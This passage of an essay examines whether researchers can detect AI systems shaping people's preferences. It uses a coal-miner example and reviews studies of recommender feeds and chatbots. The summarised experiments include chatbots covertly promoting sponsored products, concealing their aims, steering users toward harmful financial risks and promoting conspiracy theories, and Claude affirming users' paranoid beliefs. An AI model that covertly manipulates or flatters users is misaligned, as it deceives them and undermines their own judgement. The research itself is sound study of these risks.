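Small effects can still give somebody a great deal of power. If a million voters divide evenly and a platform persuades one in a hundred of one candidate's supporters to switch, the other candidate wins by 10,000 votes. Lazar calls this "stochastic manipulation", because the platform has little chance of changing any one person's mind but can be fairly sure of changing the total. A researcher could show that the platform had power over the electorate without being able to name a single voter whose opinion it had changed. This is a difficulty for the third dimension, because she would also have to show whose interests had suffered.

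### Grievances that nobody asks about

All these experiments record answers to questions that researchers chose, or actions that they offered. For their first experiment, the 2025 team picked issues with moderate public support, so that opinion could move in either direction. That makes sense for studying persuasion, but it leaves out matters on which people have no opinion because nobody has raised them. If a woman never sees an advertisement for a better job because software predicted she would not click on it, she has no view of it for an experiment to change, though she might be angry if she knew.

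The experiments are also short. The longest follow-up in the persuasion trials came after a month, and the X experiment lasted seven weeks, while Gaventa traced almost a century of the valley's history. Moving someone's rating of a minimum wage by ten points is a much smaller effect than changing what he hopes for in life, or whether he thinks people like him should have a say. Changing those things might take years and thousands of conversations, none of them meant to persuade anyone.

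Nobody can randomly assign some children to grow up with chatbots and others to grow up without them. Researchers could compare people who use chatbots heavily with people who do not, but those who choose not to use them probably differ in other ways. Lazar expects AI assistants to become the usual way of finding things out. If most people come to rely on the same few assistants, finding a comparison group will be as hard as it is in a country governed by one church or party.

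## Can a comparison with no AI influence detect shaped preferences?

Some computer scientists have tried to calculate Lukes's counterfactual for AI systems. They choose a baseline for how a person's preferences would otherwise have developed, then measure how far the system shifts those preferences from it.

### Forecasting what a feed will do

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that companies should estimate how a new feed will change its users' preferences before they release it. They train a model on records of what a platform showed people and what they clicked on, so that it can infer users' current preferences and predict how they will change. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so they have to assume a rule that connects preferences to clicks. They then run the new feed on simulated users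 and see how those users' preferences change.

"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" names a few "safe shifts" that it trusts and treats anything far from them as a reason to investigate, rather than trying to list harmful changes. The crudest safe shift is no change at all. A better one is "natural preference shifts," the way tastes would develop if the user knew about everything on offer and could choose freely. This ideal is close to Geuss's test of perfect knowledge and equally out of reach, so the paper substitutes the tastes a user would develop if the feed picked posts at random.

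The distance between the two courses is

D = Σ E[r(x, u) − r(x, s)]

Here x is the post the user chooses at a given step, u is the user's preferences under the feed, and s is the preferences the user would have had by then on the safe course. The term r is how much a person with those preferences engages with the post. E averages over possible outcomes, and Σ sums over the steps.

Suppose the miner's feed can show football or mine safety, and for three days it shows him only football. The invented numbers below show his engagement with a post of each kind.

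| Day | Football, on this feed | Football, on a random feed | Mine safety, on this feed | Mine safety, on a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The posts he chose were worth 4, 5 and 6 to him. With the tastes he would have developed on a random feed, the same posts would have been worth 4, 4 and 3, so D is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. If the safe course is instead that his tastes stay as they were on the first day, each post would have been worth 4, and D is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

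Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. A feed trained to maximise long-run engagement earned 7.49 units per user, compared with 5.71 for a feed trained to maximise engagement only one step ahead. But users whose tastes had developed naturally would have scored the long-run feed's posts at −1.09. D was therefore 8.58 for the long-run feed and 3.70 for the one-step feed. When the researchers also rewarded the long-run feed for choosing posts that users would have liked with their initial or natural tastes, its engagement fell to 5.28 and D fell to 0.71.

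Those figures come from simulated users whose inner workings the researchers knew. A platform would have only a model learned from clicks. In the simulation, the learned model still ranked the penalised feed above the manipulative one, but it overestimated the manipulative feed's overall score, giving it 7.17 when the true score was 3.36.

The researchers also built the effect they were looking for into the simulation. Simulated users gradually came to prefer whatever they expected the feed to offer, which is close to Elster's adaptation. Users with certain tastes were also more predictable and so more profitable. The results show that the calculation can work if people's tastes change in roughly this way, but they are not evidence that real feeds have this effect.

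### Which version of a person counts?

Knowing how much a feed has changed someone's preferences does not tell us whether the change was bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question with a mathematical model in which an AI system's actions can change the standard by which a person judges those actions. It counts a system as influencing people if their preferences are likely to develop differently than they would if the system did nothing.

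In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it makes him a believer, and each later one scores +100. After three rounds the total is +100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. If the designers tell the system to satisfy Bob's preferences as they are at each moment, it will convert him. Bob would be appalled by this beforehand but grateful afterwards.

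Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences a system should serve.

| Rule | Preferences the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | those the person has at each moment | it pays to replace them with ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Final | those the person ends up with | earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | those the person starts with | the system may hold the person to them |
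| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the system | the system has no reason to help the person improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | those of each moment, provided they never leave the natural course | little may remain for the system to do |
| Myopic | those of the moment, looking one step ahead | some bad influence, such as clickbait, pays at once |
| Privileged | one set that the designer considers correct | the designer has to choose it |
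| Unanimous | every set the person could come to have, each of which must prefer the system to inaction | often only inaction passes |

Serving a person's initial preferences can harm him, even though it looks cautious. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when he starts using the system, it would have to pull him back whenever he began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served this ambition would keep him writing poetry even though it made him miserable.

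The last rule is their own, and it is the most careful. But suppose a chatbot tells the miner about the dust, and one version of him, loyal to the company to the end, would rather never have heard about it. The chatbot then fails the test, because one of the people he could become would object to being told.

The examples are tiny, and the researchers assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences work. The examples prove that each rule can fail, but not that it often would. The researchers also point out that the mathematics alone may not reveal which influence is objectionable, since the same numbers can describe different situations. For example, a pupil who hates his first algebra lesson and then loves the subject has the same scores as Bob.

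### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose to limit how much AI systems change what people want, since they think some change is inevitable. Let Δ be the distance, at a given step, between a person's average preferences under the system and under a baseline. Designers would keep the sum of Δ over time within a budget B, and would never let Δ exceed a maximum δ at any step.

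In the football example, we can measure Δ by adding the gaps in the miner's two interests. Measured against the random feed, Δ is 0 on the first day, 3 on the second and 7 on the third, a total of 10. If B is 8 and δ is 5, the feed exceeds both limits. Measured against his preferences on the first day, Δ is 0, 1 and 2, a total of 3, and the feed stays well within both limits.

Kanwal and Tran describe δ in their formula as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so a system could open the whole permitted gap in a single step. A lasting change also adds to the total at every later step, so a student who learned one valuable thing on the first day would eventually exhaust the budget by remembering it. And because the formula compares averages, a system equally likely to push someone to either of two extremes might appear to have no influence.

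Kanwal and Tran offer this as a sketch and have not tested it on anyone. They let designers choose the distance, the limits and the baseline.

### What each baseline leaves out

A random feed can still be biased because it draws on whatever people have published. If the company owns the newspaper, a random selection of its articles gives the company's account of the valley. Neither that selection nor a feed that hid the danger would tell the miner about the dust, so comparing them would show no difference.

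Doing nothing is also hard to define for a chatbot. If it had not answered the miner's question, he might have asked a doctor, the preacher or nobody, and each would have left him with different wants. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor, but somebody then has to decide which tutor. If the company's schoolteacher were chosen, a chatbot that mentions lung disease would be far from the baseline.

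A person's preferences may shift a lot because he has learned something. Suppose a feed shows the miner a post about mine safety every day, and his interest in such posts rises from 1 to 4 and then to 8. With the random feed as the baseline, D is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, the same score as the feed that showed him only football. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems, which is reasonable if the score only prompts somebody to look more closely. Training a system to keep the score low is less reasonable, since that would reward it for not telling people things that change their minds.

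Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. They want a separate rule that a system must not increase the factual errors on which people's preferences depend. This rule would prohibit a chatbot from telling the miner the dust was harmless if he had known it was harmful, but it would allow a chatbot never to mention the dust, because he would be no more mistaken than before.

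The hardest case for these measures is the one Lukes cared about most, in which power keeps a grievance from forming. If the baseline is the miner's initial preferences, the score for his interest in safety is zero even when the feed has suppressed that interest, because it is low on both the first day and the third. The random feed is a better baseline, because on it his interest would have risen to 5. But D still does not capture the difference, because it assigns value only to the posts he actually chose, and he never had a safety post to choose. If his taste for football had stayed at 4 on both feeds, D would have been zero even though the feed kept him from caring about his lungs.

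Kanwal and Tran's distance detects the missing interest if the baseline would have allowed it to develop. A researcher must therefore suspect a particular grievance, and know roughly how it would have arisen, before she can choose a baseline that reveals its absence.

People are unlikely to notice that their preferences have been shaped. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that satisfied users may not realise how much better a system could serve them, because they have nothing to compare it with. Gârbacea favours personalised systems but also warns that one that satisfies people's current preferences too well may remove the friction that would have led them to reconsider those preferences.

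### Two baselines for the same conversations

Researchers do not need a model of the user if they randomly assign real people to different conditions, but they still have to choose which conditions to compare. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

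The AI may not have won people over, because about 68 per cent of the first group and 62 per cent of the second had already chosen it before any conversation took place. Talking to the AI hardly changed the overall share, while talking to a stranger cut it by about 17 points. The before-and-after comparison is rough because the second question was about a future experience, not the one people had just recalled. Still, whether the AI or the stranger appears to have changed people's preferences depends mostly on the baseline. A third group that talked to nobody would have helped.

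In another study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned some people personal topics and others non-personal topics, and let the rest choose. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would turn to an AI with a personal matter rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent, and the share who would turn to a human fell from 82.6 to 72.3 per cent. Both figures barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

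This is good evidence that confiding in a chatbot makes people more willing to do so again. Because everyone in the study used ChatGPT, the study cannot show how a month of AI use compares with a month of none. It also recorded participants' stated preferences but did not check whom they later confided in. The change is not obviously bad for them, since some may have found a patient listener, though others may have lost the habit of calling a friend.

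### When almost everyone uses AI

More than a billion people now use AI, so people who have never used it are becoming harder to find, and they live among users. If a miner avoids chatbots but his wife, his doctor and his newspaper rely on them, chatbots still influence him. Suppose chatbots reduce the share of miners with a grievance by 10 points among users and, through conversation, by 4 points among everyone else. A comparison of the two groups would show a 6-point difference and miss the 4-point reduction they have in common.

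One way to make this comparison is to pay people to stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT daily to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely.

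Zhao and colleagues did not measure political opinions or grievances, but other researchers could do so with the same design. It would show how stopping affects regular users who will stop for $40 a week, but not what they would have been like if they had never started. Gauthier and colleagues could detect the lasting effect of X's feed only because they switched the algorithm on for some users as well as off for others. An abstainer who no longer asks a chatbot about the mine may likewise keep the opinions it gave him.

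A staggered roll-out allows a comparison with people who do not have the assistant yet. Suppose a developer releases an assistant in one valley in January and in another in July, and chooses the order at random. In January, 20 per cent of miners in each valley want better ventilation. By July, just before the second release, the figure is 21 per cent in the first valley and 30 per cent in the second. Hardly anyone in the first valley has changed his mind, so a survey there alone would find no influence. The rise in the second valley suggests that the assistant may have kept a grievance from forming in the first. Because everyone in a valley gets the assistant at the same time, the comparison also includes its effect on people who do not use it but talk to those who do.

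With only two valleys, a strike or an accident in one of them could have caused the difference, so a real study would need many places. It would also identify only the effect of having the assistant six months earlier, because every valley has it after July. A developer would have to agree to the delay, and researchers would have to think to ask about ventilation before the release.

Developers can run an experiment for longer if they withhold one feature, such as memory of past conversations, from a random group of users. Comparing the groups shows what the feature adds to the rest of the system. If the assistant had learned a favorable view of the company from its training data, both groups would get the same flattering account, and the experiment would not detect the bias.

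Some changes may also be too slow for any of these experiments to detect. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X study works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than the seven weeks of that experiment. A panel study, in which researchers interview the same people repeatedly for years, could show whether such changes came before or after a person began to rely on AI. By itself it could not show that AI caused them, because whatever led the person to rely on AI may also have changed their politics. Participants also drop out. Zhao and colleagues lost about three in ten within five weeks, even though they paid them.

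In the last design, everyone uses an AI system, but the systems differ in how developers trained or instructed them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study of this kind, in which people held 12 sessions over three weeks with chatbots that differed in how readily they flattered their users. Such a study identifies the effect of flattery and can be run even if everyone uses AI.

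For Lukes's purposes, this comparison may be more useful than one with no AI, since he asks only what one party's influence changed. Suppose miners who use the developer's ordinary chatbot remain content with the dust, while similar miners who use a version that offers the medical evidence unprompted begin to ask for ventilation. The researcher would then have found a decision by the developer that changes what people want. She would still have to justify using the second version as the baseline, and her results would not show influences common to every version.

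## Can people's own reflection detect shaped preferences?

A researcher comparing two versions of a chatbot has to choose one as the baseline, and people may dispute her choice. She could rely more on the judgement of the people the chatbot influenced. One way is to compare its influence with a kind that most people accept, such as a fair discussion. Another is to tell people what the chatbot did and ask whether they still want the same things.

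### Does a chatbot move people as a fair discussion would?

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard for judging chatbots' influence on opinion. People of different parties may never agree on which way a chatbot should move opinion, but they might agree that a balanced briefing and a discussion with other citizens are a fair way to change people's minds. The paper uses the American results of four polls held between 2019 and 2023, which covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbots.

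They then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned about three-quarters of them to discuss some of these proposals with one of six leading models. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone, and they encouraged participants to explore their own views. The rest talked to the same models about travel.

The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and 44 per cent of those who took part said their views had changed. Where the earlier polls had made people more favourable to a proposal, talking to a chatbot about it tended to do the same. Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence of this association among people who had talked about travel, which suggests that the pattern came from discussing the subject, not from answering the questions twice or merely using a chatbot. However, the travel group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been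 harder to detect.

The chatbots did not reproduce one important effect of the polls. On these proposals, deliberation had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was almost unchanged and individual opinions had spread out slightly. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than strangers from another party to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

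They also warn that a chatbot and a poll may move opinion in the same direction by quite different means, and advise against training models to match the polls. A chatbot could score worse for telling people something true and important that a poll's briefing had left out.

We can infer even less about any one person from an average shift. Suppose ten miners all initially rate a ventilation law 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

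| | Ratings afterwards | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| After a deliberative poll | all ten men at 6 | +1 |
| After talking to a chatbot | five men at 9, five at 3 | +1 |

The averages match, although the chatbot has turned half the men against the law. Even if all ten had ended at 6, we could not tell from the match whether a particular miner had looked at the evidence on dust or had enjoyed the chatbot's praise for his good sense. The comparison is more useful as a warning sign. If chatbots regularly moved people the opposite way from the polls, and in a direction that benefited the company that made them, somebody should find out why. But the comparison would not detect that the chatbot and the poll's briefing had both left out the same option, such as the miners buying the mine.

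### Approval and regret

The participants in that experiment never learned how the chatbot had influenced them, so they had no chance to accept or reject the influence. People do sometimes react to a chatbot's influence without a researcher prompting them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such reactions in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

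They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that his beliefs about reality are inaccurate, his value judgements are not true to his own values, or his actions do not fit those values. By values they mean the deeper principles that guide a person in many situations, which they think each person has to discover for himself. Their definition therefore does not need a list of what is good for people. The part about beliefs resembles Lukes's power to mislead, and the parts about value judgements and actions resemble the philosophers' question of whether a preference is a person's own.

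A transcript seldom reveals what someone deeply values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential, meaning whether a person could easily have picked up a false belief or handed a personal judgement or decision to Claude. Using another Claude model to rate the transcripts, they found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of them, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer still. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The risk varied by topic, and about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind.

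In the worst cases, Claude confirmed people's suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies were plotting against them, or called a partner "toxic" and told the user to leave. Most of the users had asked for these judgments, and few disputed them.

Users also seem to have liked such conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. A thumbs-up shows that the user was pleased, by the standards he had at the time. A miner may approve of an answer that flatters him as readily as one that helps him, so we cannot tell from his rating which he received.

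Later regret is better evidence that something went wrong, because people who regret an action are comparing it with values they still hold, and they know more than they did at the time. Some people sent partners or relatives a message that Claude had written, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the rated sample, conversations with signs that people had acted against their own values were rated well below average.

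But he may regret it only because it failed. If the other person had replied warmly, he might have been delighted with the same borrowed words. A researcher could separate regret about the result from regret about the words by asking people whose messages succeeded whether they meant what they said.

Regret is also least likely where influence is deepest. In 0.048 per cent of the December conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had adopted a false belief, and most of the people they describe went on believing it. Conversations of this kind in the rated sample received above-average ratings. The researchers regard their figures as minimums, since they saw one conversation at a time and people who regret something may not return to tell a chatbot. Even a complete record would miss people whose values had changed, because they would no longer hold the standard by which they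 might have regretted the change. The miner may come to feel ashamed of sending a letter of thanks to the company that a chatbot drafted for him, but he probably won't if the chatbot has taught him to be grateful.

### Telling people how they were influenced

An experimenter who has deliberately produced a desire in someone can apply Christman's test without waiting for him to discover the influence himself. She can tell him exactly how she produced the desire and see whether he rejects it.

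Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came close to doing this. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4 per cent chose one, about what chance would produce. Among people who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2 per cent chose one, and fewer than a quarter of this group noticed any bias.

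Everyone then chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar. The researchers explained what they had done, named the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. In the groups that a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, from a starting level of 30 to 39 per cent. Most people who had wanted the book still wanted it when they knew why they had chosen it, so by Christman's test their preference was their own.

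Two features of the experiment make this less reassuring. The five-point fall covers everyone in these groups, including people who had picked an unsponsored book and had less to reconsider. More importantly, the second choice was between the book and a dollar. The models seem to have succeeded largely by making other books less appealing, describing them flatly or attaching warnings to them. A reader who learned that her book was sponsored still did not know what she had missed, and nobody offered her the catalogue again. Likewise, a miner who learns that the company chose his schoolbooks cannot judge the effect until he sees the chapters it left out.

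Supplying the missing facts has a larger effect, but it also introduces a new influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these people that the model had misled them and had GPT-4o rebut the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly six points below where it had started.

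If the disclosure had only cancelled the effect of the first conversation, belief should have returned to its starting level. It fell below that level, so the correction must have had an effect of its own. This was probably good for the participants, since an automated check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false. But it means that we can't treat a corrected opinion as the one a person would have held if nobody had interfered. If a miner hears first from the company's chatbot and then from the union's, both may have shaped his final view.

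A person can also keep a view after being told how it was shaped, without having endorsed that influence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with an assistant that suggested biased text. Those who used the assistant moved towards its position, and most people were unaware of the bias and its influence on them. Warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. Scientific American reports that even people who accepted none of the suggested text shifted their views.

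These people kept their new opinions after learning that the assistant was biased, but this does not show that they passed Christman's test. Someone who does not believe that the assistant changed his mind has not approved of the change. A researcher should therefore ask him whether he accepts her account of how he came to his view. It would help to show him what he wrote on the subject before he used the assistant.

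### Warnings during the conversation

Other researchers have told people about an influence while it was happening. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any label, the chatbot raised support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling it as an AI made no real difference, and almost everyone already knew it was one. When a card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

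*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed warnings. Its 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as taking big risks with their savings. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice and could from then on open any reply to see which phrase was manipulative, what the tactic was called and which hidden aim it served. People without these warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people who had them.

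Both experiments suggest that a large part of the influence depended on people not knowing about it, which is useful evidence for anyone looking for the third dimension of power. But they do not quite carry out Christman's test, because people who know that a chatbot is trying to influence them can argue with it as they go, so the belief may never form. Smith and colleagues could have tested beliefs that had already formed, because at the end they revealed the hidden aim to everyone, including those who had received no warnings. They then asked people to rate the chatbot's advice again but did not ask again about the belief itself, so we cannot tell how many would have given it up.

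Warnings can also make people reject good advice. If the miner learns that a chatbot has instructions to recruit him to the union, he may discount what it tells him about the dust, even though it is true. To check for this, a researcher could truthfully tell another group that their chatbot's only instruction was to be accurate. If they moved away from their opinions just as much, the disclosure would have measured suspicion of chatbots in general rather than rejection of a particular influence.

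Outside an experiment, somebody also has to know what to disclose. Smith and colleagues' warnings relied on the chatbot's own record of which tactic it had selected. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's judgements hardly agreed with theirs at all. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want the law to require companies to disclose a chatbot's purpose, and want auditors to be able to check those disclosures. Otherwise people can reflect only on the influences that a company chooses to disclose, and the miner's employer would probably not choose to disclose the dust.

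### Reflection with a chatbot's help

All these tests rely on people's ability to step back and judge what has influenced them, and many people now do their thinking with an AI system. Suppose the miner finds out that the company paid for the chatbot he has been using. He asks a different one whether he should still trust the company. If its answers flatter him, or if its training data on the valley came from the company's newspaper, he may keep his old opinion and feel that he has examined it thoroughly. Christman's test had the same weakness when the miner judged the company's sermons by standards he had learned from them.

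The evidence so far gives some support to this worry. In the conversations with high potential for distorted value judgements, Sharma and colleagues found people repeatedly asking questions such as "am I wrong", and Claude giving a verdict when it could have helped them work out what they cared about. Costello's participants thought the model promoting a conspiracy theory was more collaborative and made better arguments than the one arguing against it. This is understandable, because they had chosen theories they found partly credible and the model was agreeing with them. But it suggests that people asking for help with their thinking may prefer a helper that does not raise doubts about an influence on them.

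An AI system can also assist reflection without giving its own opinion. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2021 online deliberative poll of 962 Americans about climate and energy. Software moderated their 104 small groups. It prompted people who had said nothing, stepped in when someone was abusive, and asked the group whether it had covered the arguments before moving on. The arguments for and against each proposal came from briefing materials, as in an ordinary deliberative poll.

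Republicans became considerably more favourable to action on climate change, which brought the parties closer on the issues that had divided them most, while Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants. The views of the 661 people in the control group changed little overall. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators. A year later, participants who thought climate important were more likely than similar controls to want Democrats to control Congress, and those who thought it unimportant were less likely. Discussion seems to have helped people connect their vote with their own priorities, and it did not lead them all to the same party.

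This is encouraging, but Fishkin and colleagues did not randomly assign some groups to a human moderator, so they cannot say whether the software affected anyone's conclusions. The software also had little opportunity to affect them. A system that summarised the discussion would have much more, since it would determine which remarks were repeated. It might reduce one miner's account of his brother's lungs to "some concerns about health" and report the foreman's figures on ventilation costs in full.

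Using another company's model to help people reflect may be a weak safeguard. Hewitt and colleagues tested six models from six different companies and found no significant differences overall in how they moved opinion. That may be because all six gave sound information, or because they had learned from much the same sources. If the miner consulted all six and they agreed, he would still not have six independent opinions.

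Instructions can help with false claims. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds. But a chatbot that follows this instruction can still leave things out and give verdicts on people's lives. Developers could train it to ask questions and offer several points of view when someone wants a moral judgement. They cannot expect users' ratings to bring this about, since users gave high ratings to the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's models for predicting which answers people will prefer, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged answers that take over a person's judgement.

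The best check on AI-assisted reflection would be to compare it with other kinds. A researcher could tell a large number of miners the same facts about the dust and about who had kept those facts from them, then randomly assign the men to think it over alone, with other miners, with a doctor and a mine manager who disagree, or with a chatbot. If the men who used the chatbot ended up more content with the company than all the others, she would have good reason to suspect the chatbot. If all the groups reached the same conclusion, she could be more confident that it was the miners' own, provided the men assigned to think alone had not also used a chatbot.
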